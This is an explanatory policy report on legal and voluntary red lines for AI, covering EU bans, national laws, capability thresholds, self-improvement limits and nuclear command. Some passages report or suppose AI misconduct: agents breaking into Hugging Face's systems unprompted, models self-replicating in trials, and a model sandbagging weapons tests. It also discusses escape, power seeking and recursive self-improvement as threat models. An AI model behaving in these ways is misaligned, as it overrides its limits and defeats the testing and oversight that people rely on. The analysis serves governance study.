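Article 5 forbids, by default, the use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. For example, police could not by default mount cameras at a city's main railway station and compare every passing face with a watchlist of 5,000 people who have outstanding warrants, many of them for shoplifting. WilmerHale points out that this ban covers only use, so a vendor may still sell the system.

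Police may use one of the exceptions only if their country has passed a law that permits it. Each EU member state can adopt all the exceptions, some of them or none, so in a country without such a law the plan ends here. (Denmark and Ireland have treaty opt-outs that largely free their police from this part of the Act.)

If the country has adopted every exception, the police may scan faces where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

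- searching for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable
- finding or identifying a suspect in a serious crime

The third purpose covers only offences that are on a list annexed to the Act and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices* sets out the list. Shoplifting is not on the list, so the police cannot use the watchlist as it stands.

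The police return with a narrower plan to scan for a man suspected of armed robbery, an offence on the list, who is expected to pass through the station on Friday. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. They then need permission from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding. They can get it only if objective evidence or clear indications show that the scan is necessary and proportionate, with strict limits on its duration, location and targets. In a genuine emergency, the police can start scanning and apply within 24 hours. If permission is then refused, they must stop at once and delete everything.

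Police may use the facial recognition system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. If it matches a face, an officer has to check the match, because the police may not take a decision that harms the person legally based on the match alone. They must also notify the data protection and market surveillance authorities.

Critics say these exceptions defeat the purpose of the ban. To find one robber, the cameras have to scan every commuter, which is the intrusion the ban was meant to prevent. The city also has to buy and install the equipment beforehand, and a later government could find new uses for it. A "foreseeable" terrorist threat might last for years in a large capital. The police can also avoid Article 5 by recording the video and searching it afterwards. The Act's looser rules for high-risk systems then apply, and these allow up to 48 hours to seek authorisation.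 An intelligence service may be able to avoid both sets of rules through the national-security exemption.

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament let police use face recognition for all minor offences, including attendance at a Pride march that the government wanted to ban. Civil-liberties groups argued that this breached Article 5 of the EU AI Act, because joining a march is far less serious than armed robbery and the other crimes for which the article lets police use real-time face recognition. They and others also disputed whether the Hungarian system, which compares still images with a database, works quickly enough to count as "real-time".

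Supporters of the EU's ban on live facial recognition by police can reply that its exceptions still exclude most of what police would like to do. Outside the EU, London's Metropolitan Police have scanned shoppers against watchlists of thousands of names. Police in the EU could not scan people at a station against a 5,000-name list, or run a permanent camera with no named target. Supporters can add that a judge has to approve each use, and that the parent of an abducted child would find an absolute ban hard to defend.

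The supporters are right that the exceptions, as written, are too specific to negate the ban. But if courts approve nearly every request in practice, the critics will have been right. National authorities must report each year how many authorisation requests were decided and with what result, and the Commission must publish annual reports based on their figures. In Schwab and colleagues' terms, the rule is a conditional ban, even though it appears in a list that many people describe as absolute.

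### The ban on nudification apps

"Nudification" apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. The EU agreed to ban them in May 2026 after global outrage over non-consensual nudes made with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The ban is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act, mainly to simplify it and postpone some of its duties. The law took effect on 27 July, but companies had until 2 December to comply with the new bans, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026).

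The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds two bans to Article 5. The first covers AI that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The second covers AI that does the same for child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

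A provider, meaning the company that puts a system on the market, can breach either ban in two ways. The first is to offer a system intended to make such material. The second is to offer a general image generator without reasonable and adequate safeguards when the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and a user can get it without significant technical modification. The law's preamble suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering prompts and outputs. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

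This makes the new bans unusual in Article 5. The ban on social scoring is a use line, so a general-purpose model that could score citizens is legal. The nudification ban is partly a behaviour line, because a developer has to build a system that reliably does not produce the images even when a user asks. According to the preamble, providers may still develop the capability but may not put it on the market without safeguards.

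Deployers, the Act's term for those who use an AI system under their own authority, breach the bans only if they intend to make the material. The Act imposes no duties on people who use AI in a purely personal capacity. If a teenager privately uses an app to turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude, the teenager's conduct is a matter for criminal law, while the Act applies to the app's maker.

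The exclusions are fairly narrow. The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoonish depictions, medical uses such as anatomical simulation, or edits that do not increase exposure, such as brightening an existing picture. The ban on child abuse material does not apply where national law recognises a defence for people acting with legal authority, such as police conducting investigations or testers checking whether a system's safeguards work.

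The word "reasonable" leaves some room for balancing, and a company whose filters failed could claim they were the best available. But a ban on any system that could produce a nude would have covered almost every image generator and probably been impossible to enforce. Open-weight models are a harder problem, since anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. The law requires their developers to take only those corrective measures that are reasonable given how they released the model.

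### Fines and enforcers

A company that breaches Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €1 billion is €70 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudification site with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000, which it might treat as a cost of doing business, although regulators can also order the site off the market.

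The ceiling on fines may not apply to governments. The Act lets each member state decide how far its public authorities can be fined, so a police force that ignored the station rules might pay nothing. This is a serious gap, because several of the bans mainly concern the police.

The AI Act's bans took effect in February 2025, but the rules on fines did not apply until 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when its AI Office and national authorities started enforcing the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the enforcement system "highly fragmented and decentralized". National authorities handle most cases, while the AI Office supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office would usually handle a chatbot like Grok, while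 a national regulator would usually handle a small app that runs on another company's model.

### Bans outside the EU

Other governments have banned some of the same uses, usually more narrowly. Texas passed its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act in 2025, after legislators dropped a much broader bill. China has no single list of banned AI uses and spreads its prohibitions across rules on face recognition, synthetic media and personal data. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has no such list either, but the country's election law bans deepfakes close to a vote. Vietnam and Kazakhstan both adopted general AI laws with prohibited practices in late 2025. Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338 in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

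| Jurisdiction | Main bans | Who must comply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (in force January 2026) | AI intended to encourage self-harm, violence or crime; AI built solely to make child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes; social scoring | Developers and deployers; for social scoring, government bodies only | Up to $200,000 for a violation that the offender cannot cure |
| China (face recognition rules in force June 2025) | Face recognition devices in hotel rooms, public toilets, changing rooms and similar private spaces; AI-made fake news, under separate rules | Organisations and individuals | Up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover for serious breaches of personal data law |
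| South Korea (in force January 2024) | Deepfake campaign material in the 90 days before an election | Everyone | Up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won |
| Vietnam (in force March 2026) | Seriously harmful deception with simulated people or events; exploiting vulnerable groups; disabling human oversight | Organisations and individuals | Administrative or criminal sanctions under other rules |
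| Kazakhstan (in force January 2026) | Manipulation; exploiting vulnerability; social scoring; emotion recognition without consent | Owners and users of AI systems | Liability under other Kazakh laws |
| Brazil (Senate text, 2024) | Manipulation; exploiting vulnerability; crime prediction from profiling; social scoring by the state; live face recognition, with exceptions; autonomous weapons | Developers, suppliers and users | Up to R$50 million per violation, or 2 per cent of a company's turnover |

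The most common bans cover manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. Texas has a version of these bans, but it requires proof that the developer or deployer intended the harm, whereas in the EU a harmful effect can be enough. A company that optimised a chatbot for engagement, only for it to end up encouraging self-harm, would have a better defence in Texas than in the EU. Texas also gives an offender 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue.

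Texas, Kazakhstan and Brazil ban social scoring, but the Texas and Brazilian bans apply only to government, so neither would cover an insurer that scored its customers' lifestyles. The other common bans are on sexual images and deceptive deepfakes, perhaps because the victims are easy to identify and no large industry defends the practice.

Governments are much less willing to give up live face recognition. The Brazilian bill would forbid it in public spaces but would let police use it to recapture fugitives and carry out arrest warrants. The 5,000-name watchlist that failed at the European station might therefore be legal in São Paulo. China's rules prohibit face recognition in changing rooms but allow police cameras on the street.

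Nearly all of these bans restrict how people use AI. Vietnam's ban on disabling human oversight comes closest to addressing the fear of losing control of AI, but it covers people who tamper with the controls, not AI systems that escape them.

### Enforcement so far

Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the day the ban took effect, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament described in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green MEP who has been targeted with deepfakes, criticised the lack of enforcement.

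One day is too short to judge a law, but the operators are hard to reach, as Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) had shown two months earlier in *Targeted and Ignored*. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50, including 46 women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Manipulated images of eight women were live on the sites. Pages about another 22 members had a link to a nudification tool beside the member's portrait or biography. Most of the sites are small, and many operate from outside the EU, where a European fine has little effect.

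The Commission has therefore started with the companies that lead users to the apps. On 2 December, it sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to its announcement, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. It used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, rather than the AI Act. Shultz and colleagues recommend also requiring payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. That seems more promising, since an anonymous operator can ignore a regulator but still needs a way to take payments.

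Much of the earlier enforcement against practices that Article 5 now bans relied on privacy law, mainly the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The best-known target is Clearview AI, an American company that scraped billions of photographs from the internet and sold police a tool to search them. The Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, disputed that European law applied to it. In response, the Dutch authority examined whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. Article 5 now explicitly bans this kind of scraping, so regulators no longer have to argue that it is illegal, but the ban does not help them collect the fines.

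Regulators have had more success against organisations within their reach. Sweden's data protection authority fined the country's police in 2021 for using Clearview. Hungary's authority fined a bank 250 million forints in 2022 for using AI to analyse emotions in recorded calls with customers. In the Hungarian case, the older data protection law covered a use that Article 5 would not forbid, because the bank's customers are neither its employees nor its students.

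Courts have also acted without any AI-specific ban. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government system that combined data from many agencies to flag possible welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for using face recognition to identify a man who had travelled on the Moscow metro with a protest placard, and then to find and arrest him. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle claims under a 2009 state law that it had captured people's facial data without consent. The law requires companies to ask first rather than banning face recognition, and it lets the state attorney general sue for up to $25,000 per violation.

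## How are red lines drawn around dangerous AI capabilities?

Bans on uses of AI leave two dangers mostly uncovered. First, a model can help someone do something already illegal, such as making a biological weapon. A further ban on asking AI for help would hardly deter a person who is ready to commit mass murder, and the police would probably learn of the breach too late. Second, a model can do harm that nobody asked for. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on their own, so a ban on uses would have had no user to apply to. To limit either danger, someone has to examine the model itself, preferably before release, and decide what level of ability is too dangerous.

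### The Beijing statement

In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on five red lines. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* names Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories. On the second day, the researchers took the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

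**Replication and improvement.** Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system may have the ability to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This limits capability, so a model that could copy itself would cross the line even if it had never done so. Because the system must also need human help, an employee's permission would not be enough, though it might be under the later *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. On a strict reading, the line had been crossed by December 2024, when researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models, equipped with suitable tools, had copied themselves in 50 and 90 per cent of trials. The computers used had no serious defences, which makes the result less alarming, but the statement contains no exception for such conditions.

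Under the red line on power seeking, no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". This line restricts a system's behaviour, and an inspector would need considerable judgement to decide what counts as "unduly".

Under the Beijing statement, no system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". Testers can apply this only by comparing a model with a baseline, and the choice of baseline matters a great deal. If they compare each new model with the one before, every increase may look small while the total grows large. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses this by comparing a model's help with that of tools available in 2021. The Beijing statement does not set a baseline or specify whether "actors" means amateurs or state laboratories.

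**Cyberattacks.** Under the statement, no system should be able to independently carry out attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The Hugging Face breach showed that models can attack a real company without instructions. Whether they could also cause "serious" losses depends on the threshold, for which the statement gives no figure.

The red line on deception is that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other red lines. It protects the testing that the other lines rely on. A model that recognised a test for weapons capabilities and deliberately did badly would be judged safe, which would make it more dangerous than a model whose capabilities the test detected.

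The signatories also wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, and to let companies sell only from countries whose rules had passed an international audit. They put the burden of proof on developers and asked them to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a follow-up proposal under which developers would show their own national authorities that their systems will not cross the Beijing lines.

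Later lists are longer. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) names seven areas that participants discussed, including large-scale manipulation, children's safety and autonomous control of critical infrastructure, though the participants did not fully agree on specific lines. None of these documents is binding, but they gave governments and companies a list of dangers to work from, and the rules that followed cover much the same dangers.

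### The Seoul commitments

Two months after the Beijing meeting, Britain and South Korea hosted an AI summit in Seoul where sixteen companies signed voluntary promises. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and one Chinese developer, Zhipu, and other companies joined later.

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) ask each company to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The company must then monitor how close its models are to those thresholds, explain how it chose them, and give examples of situations it would consider intolerable. If it cannot keep the risk below the threshold, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

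That last promise has the form of a red line, and it is the strongest language that leading developers have accepted together. But each company decides where its own threshold lies, whether a model has reached it and whether the safeguards are good enough. Two companies could find the same ability in their models and reach opposite decisions without either breaking the promise. Two provisions are meant to limit this freedom: companies are to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate, and outsiders should be able to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Companies may change their approach, provided they publish their reasons.

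Apart from the companies' pledge, 27 nations agreed at Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Shared thresholds would have removed the pledge's main weakness, but more than two years later, civil-society groups were still asking governments to agree on one.

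### What compute thresholds do

Lawmakers who want to regulate dangerous models first have to decide which models to look at, and most have used training compute. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts. The usual rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data):

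training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. This is just above the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about an eighth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

| Training operations | Where | Effect of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU | A general-purpose model's provider has transparency and copyright duties |
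| 10²⁵ | EU | The law presumes systemic risk, and the provider must also assess and reduce it |
| 10²⁶ | California and New York | The model counts as a frontier model, and its developer has safety and reporting duties |

None of these figures triggers a ban, because compute is only a rough measure of a model's capability and a poor measure of its danger. A very large model might be harmless, while a small one trained on genetic data could help a weapons maker. If the figure only determines who must run tests, a mistake means some expense and paperwork for the developer of a harmless model. A ban at the same figure would outlaw the harmless model and permit the dangerous one. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI partly accounted for this by setting a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models but only 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. President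 Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A fixed compute threshold can also become outdated as more models pass it. In a July 2025 statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of that chapter of the EU's code of practice wrote that they expected it to cover only about five to fifteen companies. However, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the figure, give companies a quick way to contest it, and explore thresholds based on capability. The law already lets the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training used less compute, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

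### The EU code of practice

The AI Act requires companies with systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the risks but gives little detail about how. The code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, provides that detail. Signing it is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding either way, and a company that does not sign has to prove its compliance by other means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the large Chinese developers are not on the list.

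The code specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Under loss of control it mentions self-replication, self-improvement, deception and power-seeking, so the code covers all five subjects of the Beijing statement. But the Beijing statement held that no system should do these things, while the code requires companies to keep the risks at an acceptable level.

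The company defines what risk is acceptable. For each of the four risks, it must set measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It must also add a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail. The company may proceed only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment. The rule covers development and internal use as well as sale, which matters because a model can escape or help an insider long before customers see it.

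CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies have to set the tiers in advance and so cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release. This constraint is limited, because a company may update its framework if it records what it changed and why, and the code does not forbid relaxing it. The code also does not require a company to protect a model against theft if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download. Thieves would gain little from such a model, but the exemption means that the least cautious developer of open-weight models can lower the security standard for every company with less capable models.

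Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 24 August its AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties.

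The office may need to be more demanding. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. Yet Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

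### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Its strictest duties apply to frontier model developers with annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists the other main duties: publishing a report before releasing each new frontier model, sending risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and reporting critical safety incidents.

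California law defines catastrophic risk but leaves each company to set its own threshold. According to a California Assembly analysis, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. The law does not stop a company from releasing a model that meets this description, but the company could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it broke its own framework or made a materially false statement about the risk.

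SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a stricter version of SB 53. The legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed in much the same way. The version legislators passed in June 2025 forbade developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition and replaced most of the text with rules modelled on California's. New York adds a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours instead of California's usual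 15 days, and an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Both states therefore nearly put a red line on capabilities into law, but settled for transparency. Opponents of the stricter bills had a reasonable complaint, since "unreasonable risk" is vague and a company could not know beforehand whether a court would agree with its judgement. Legislators could have answered that complaint with a clearer test, but they removed the prohibition instead.

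### China's framework

A Chinese national standards committee on cybersecurity published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second in September 2025. The framework warns about models that spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and AI that escapes human control. Developers are to exclude sensitive data on such weapons from training. The second version proposes grading risks by the setting in which people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread.

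The framework is guidance, carries no penalties, and sets no compute threshold or test score at which a developer has to stop. China's binding rules on generative AI do require companies to complete a security assessment and register certain public services before launch, which gives the Chinese government more power over releases than the US federal government or California has. But the tests used in that process mostly cover forbidden content, personal data and discrimination. A regulator could use the same power to hold back a model with dangerous scientific abilities, but the framework doesn't require it to.

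Some Chinese researchers want firmer limits. At the Seoul summit, the head of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, called for international consensus on red lines. In July 2025 his organisation and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a voluntary framework that uses "red lines" for intolerable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings that a model is approaching them.

| Regime | Who sets the threshold | What it measures | What must follow |
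|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (voluntary) | Each company | Severe risk after safeguards | Mitigation, or no development or deployment |
| EU code (voluntary way to meet binding duties) | Each company, under the Commission's supervision | Model capabilities in four risk areas | No further development, sale or use until the risk is acceptable |
| SB 53 (binding) | The company; the state defines catastrophic risk | Capabilities that could cause catastrophe | Publication, reporting and obedience to the company's own framework |
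| RAISE Act (binding from 2027) | The company, as in California | Much the same as in California | Much the same, with faster incident reports |
| China's framework (guidance) | No fixed threshold | Setting, intelligence and scale of use | Recommended controls |

### A worked case: help with a biological weapon

Suppose an American company with annual revenues of $2 billion has trained a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Before releasing the model, the company runs an experiment with volunteers who have little training in biology. Half of them work through a harmless planning exercise with only the internet, and the other half also use the model. The group with the model does far better. Independent biologists conclude that the model would bring a determined novice significantly closer to making a biological weapon.

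The company's own framework applies first. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, a model that can give novices meaningful help of this kind is rated "high", and the company must have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for help with such weapons. Two months later OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent, which it treated as "high" in biology as a precaution. Both companies added filters and monitoring.

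In the EU, a company that has signed the code must compare the result with the risk tiers it has set. It has to test the model at least as thoroughly as a likely attacker would, which may mean removing the safeguards first, and it must normally bring in independent evaluators. If the risk is unacceptable, the company cannot proceed. It might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter answers, or limit access to vetted laboratories, and then assess the risk again. Before the release, it must send the AI Office a detailed report justifying its decision. If the office disagrees, it can run its own evaluation and require changes or a withdrawal. This is the only one of the regimes that gives a public authority a clear legal route to keep this model off the market because of what the tests found.

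California would require the company to do what its published framework promises and to summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk when it releases the model. If the company uses the model internally, its summaries to the state must also cover the resulting risks. According to the California Legislature, these summaries are normally due every three months. The test result is not in itself a critical safety incident, because nobody has been hurt, so the 15-day deadline does not apply. The company may release the model with filters if its framework allows that. New York's law will have much the same effect from January 2027, but under the bill its legislature first passed, the release might have been unlawful.

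A Chinese developer with the same result could follow the national framework's advice on removing weapons data and restricting misuse. It would also have to register any public chatbot, and officials could object during that process.

The Beijing statement would treat the case differently, but how differently depends on what it means by "AI system", which it leaves open. If the term means the finished product with its filters, good safeguards could bring the model back within the red line. If it means the underlying model, no filter would be enough, because anyone who steals the model or gets around its defences could still use the ability. The second reading is safer but would sacrifice a lot, since the same knowledge helps researchers develop vaccines. Regulators have all chosen something like the first reading. That choice looks defensible for a model that stays on the company's servers,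 but it is much harder to defend for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can never recall it.

### How companies have moved their own thresholds

Since most of these regimes enforce thresholds that companies write for themselves, a company can comply by changing the threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and said it would handle persuasion through other policies. It also added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change and still keeps its own protections at a higher level.

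Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a unilateral commitment, in place since 2023, to pause training if the company's models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The new version separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and put several of the strictest measures in the second group. In exchange, the company promised to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safeguards. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

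The argument has some force, and it is also why people want governments to set the limits. But a limit that a company keeps only while its competitors do gives little protection in a race, which is when it would be needed. Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop a model at all in the extreme case. Those commitments let companies change their approach if they explain why, and Anthropic did. SB 53 likewise requires a large developer to publish material changes to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Under these rules, outsiders will find out when a company weakens a threshold but cannot prevent it.

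### The proposed limit on recursive self-improvement

Campaigners have tried to get governments to take over the threshold for AI that improves itself. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued on 24 September 2026 with the French safety centre CeSIA and The Future Society, asks them to "limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) until it can be done safely". It came out during the UN General Assembly, in the same week that a coalition of national leaders called for human control of frontier models. The groups argue that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond and that self-improving AI would widen the gap. They say a limit would therefore give institutions more time to deal with other risks as well.

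The statement says that companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits" and proposes that governments turn those limits into a common threshold that independent bodies verify. An independent authority could make developers demonstrate safety, including for models they use only internally. Covering internal models is essential because a self-improving system would work inside the company, where rules on sales do not apply. Auditors would decide what to test and could publish their findings, and governments would prepare ways to shut systems down in a crisis.

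The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had asked companies to limit the practice earlier that month. In *We must pressure AI companies*, a Future of Life Institute response to the leaders' call, Brakel (2026) urged governments to press companies for an immediate limit and to invest in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China. The campaign then focused on one developer, Anthropic, in the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published on 18 November.

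The main objection is that nobody has defined a threshold that an inspector could measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes a "compounding feedback loop", which conveys the danger but does not specify where ordinary automation ends. Jackson addresses this problem in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. If so, no one yet knows how to satisfy the condition "until it can be done safely", and the limit could become a permanent ban or, more probably, go unenforced.

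OpenAI's 2025 framework defined its critical level for AI self-improvement as either an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or a full generation of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Someone with access to the company's records could measure the speed of progress, but the warning would come late. By the time an inspector had confirmed several months of fivefold acceleration, the company would have gone through several generations of models, and the inspector might be unable to test the latest. The definition based on an agent's skill would give an earlier warning but is easier to dispute.

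A government could avoid some of this by regulating the process instead of the ability. It might require a named person to approve every large training run that AI agents have designed, and cap the compute agents may use for research without such approval. Inspectors could check both against computer logs. This resembles the Beijing wording on human approval and assistance, and drafters could tighten the rule as they learned more. But approval can become a formality if, for example, an engineer complies by signing off thousands of lines of machine-written code in an afternoon, with no real control over the work.

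Competition makes the choice harder. Conitzer also analyses how one party should decide whether to start recursive self-improvement when another faces the same decision. A company that expects its rival to go ahead gains little safety by waiting and may lose its position. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its promise to pause. A shared threshold would help only if each side could see that the other was keeping to it.

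## What have governments agreed about AI in weapons and nuclear command?

The EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention and the UN's new AI bodies all leave out military AI, so limits on its use have to come mainly from statements by national leaders and from arms-control talks. The clearest limit major powers have stated in this way is that a human must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

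### Human control of nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, in November 2024 and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government reported this in its own account of the meeting, and neither signed anything. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point out that the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Each already thought the restraint sensible for its own reasons and did not make it conditional on the other side doing the same. A breach by one country would therefore give the other little reason to follow, but either could drop the policy without breaking a treaty.

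The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022. In a joint paper for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they promised to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Britain's defence AI policy and the US Nuclear Posture Review of the same year contain similar promises. These are all policy statements, which a later government can change.

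The word "informing" makes the 2022 promise broader than the one in Lima. Suppose an AI system reports that enemy missiles will land in twelve minutes, and a president who has no time to question the report orders a launch. This would satisfy the Lima wording, because a human made the decision, but the 2022 wording would also require a person to be involved in producing the warning. The Lima statement would not require a person to assess warnings, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

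In May 2024 Paul Dean, a US State Department official, invited China and Russia to match the three countries' promise. China partly did so in Lima. Russia does not appear to have made a comparable public pledge. It inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for getting launch orders through if an attack killed the country's leaders. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, said that a crew in a bunker would still make the final decision, so Russia may keep humans in charge in practice.

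The nuclear powers have resisted attempts to turn their pledges into a wider rule. In 2025 Mexico and other countries proposed a UN resolution calling for human oversight and control within the systems that govern nuclear weapons. A General Assembly committee adopted it by 115 votes to eight, with the United States and other nuclear-armed states voting against it, according to TRANSCEND's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*. They probably objected partly because those systems include early warning and communications, where armed forces see uses for AI, while the Lima statement covers only the final decision. UN Secretary-General António Guterres is also concerned about the wider systems. In November 2026 he told the Security Council that integrating AI with nuclear command, control and communications was a recipe for catastrophe, Xinhua's *UN chief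 calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported.

### The United States and China in 2026

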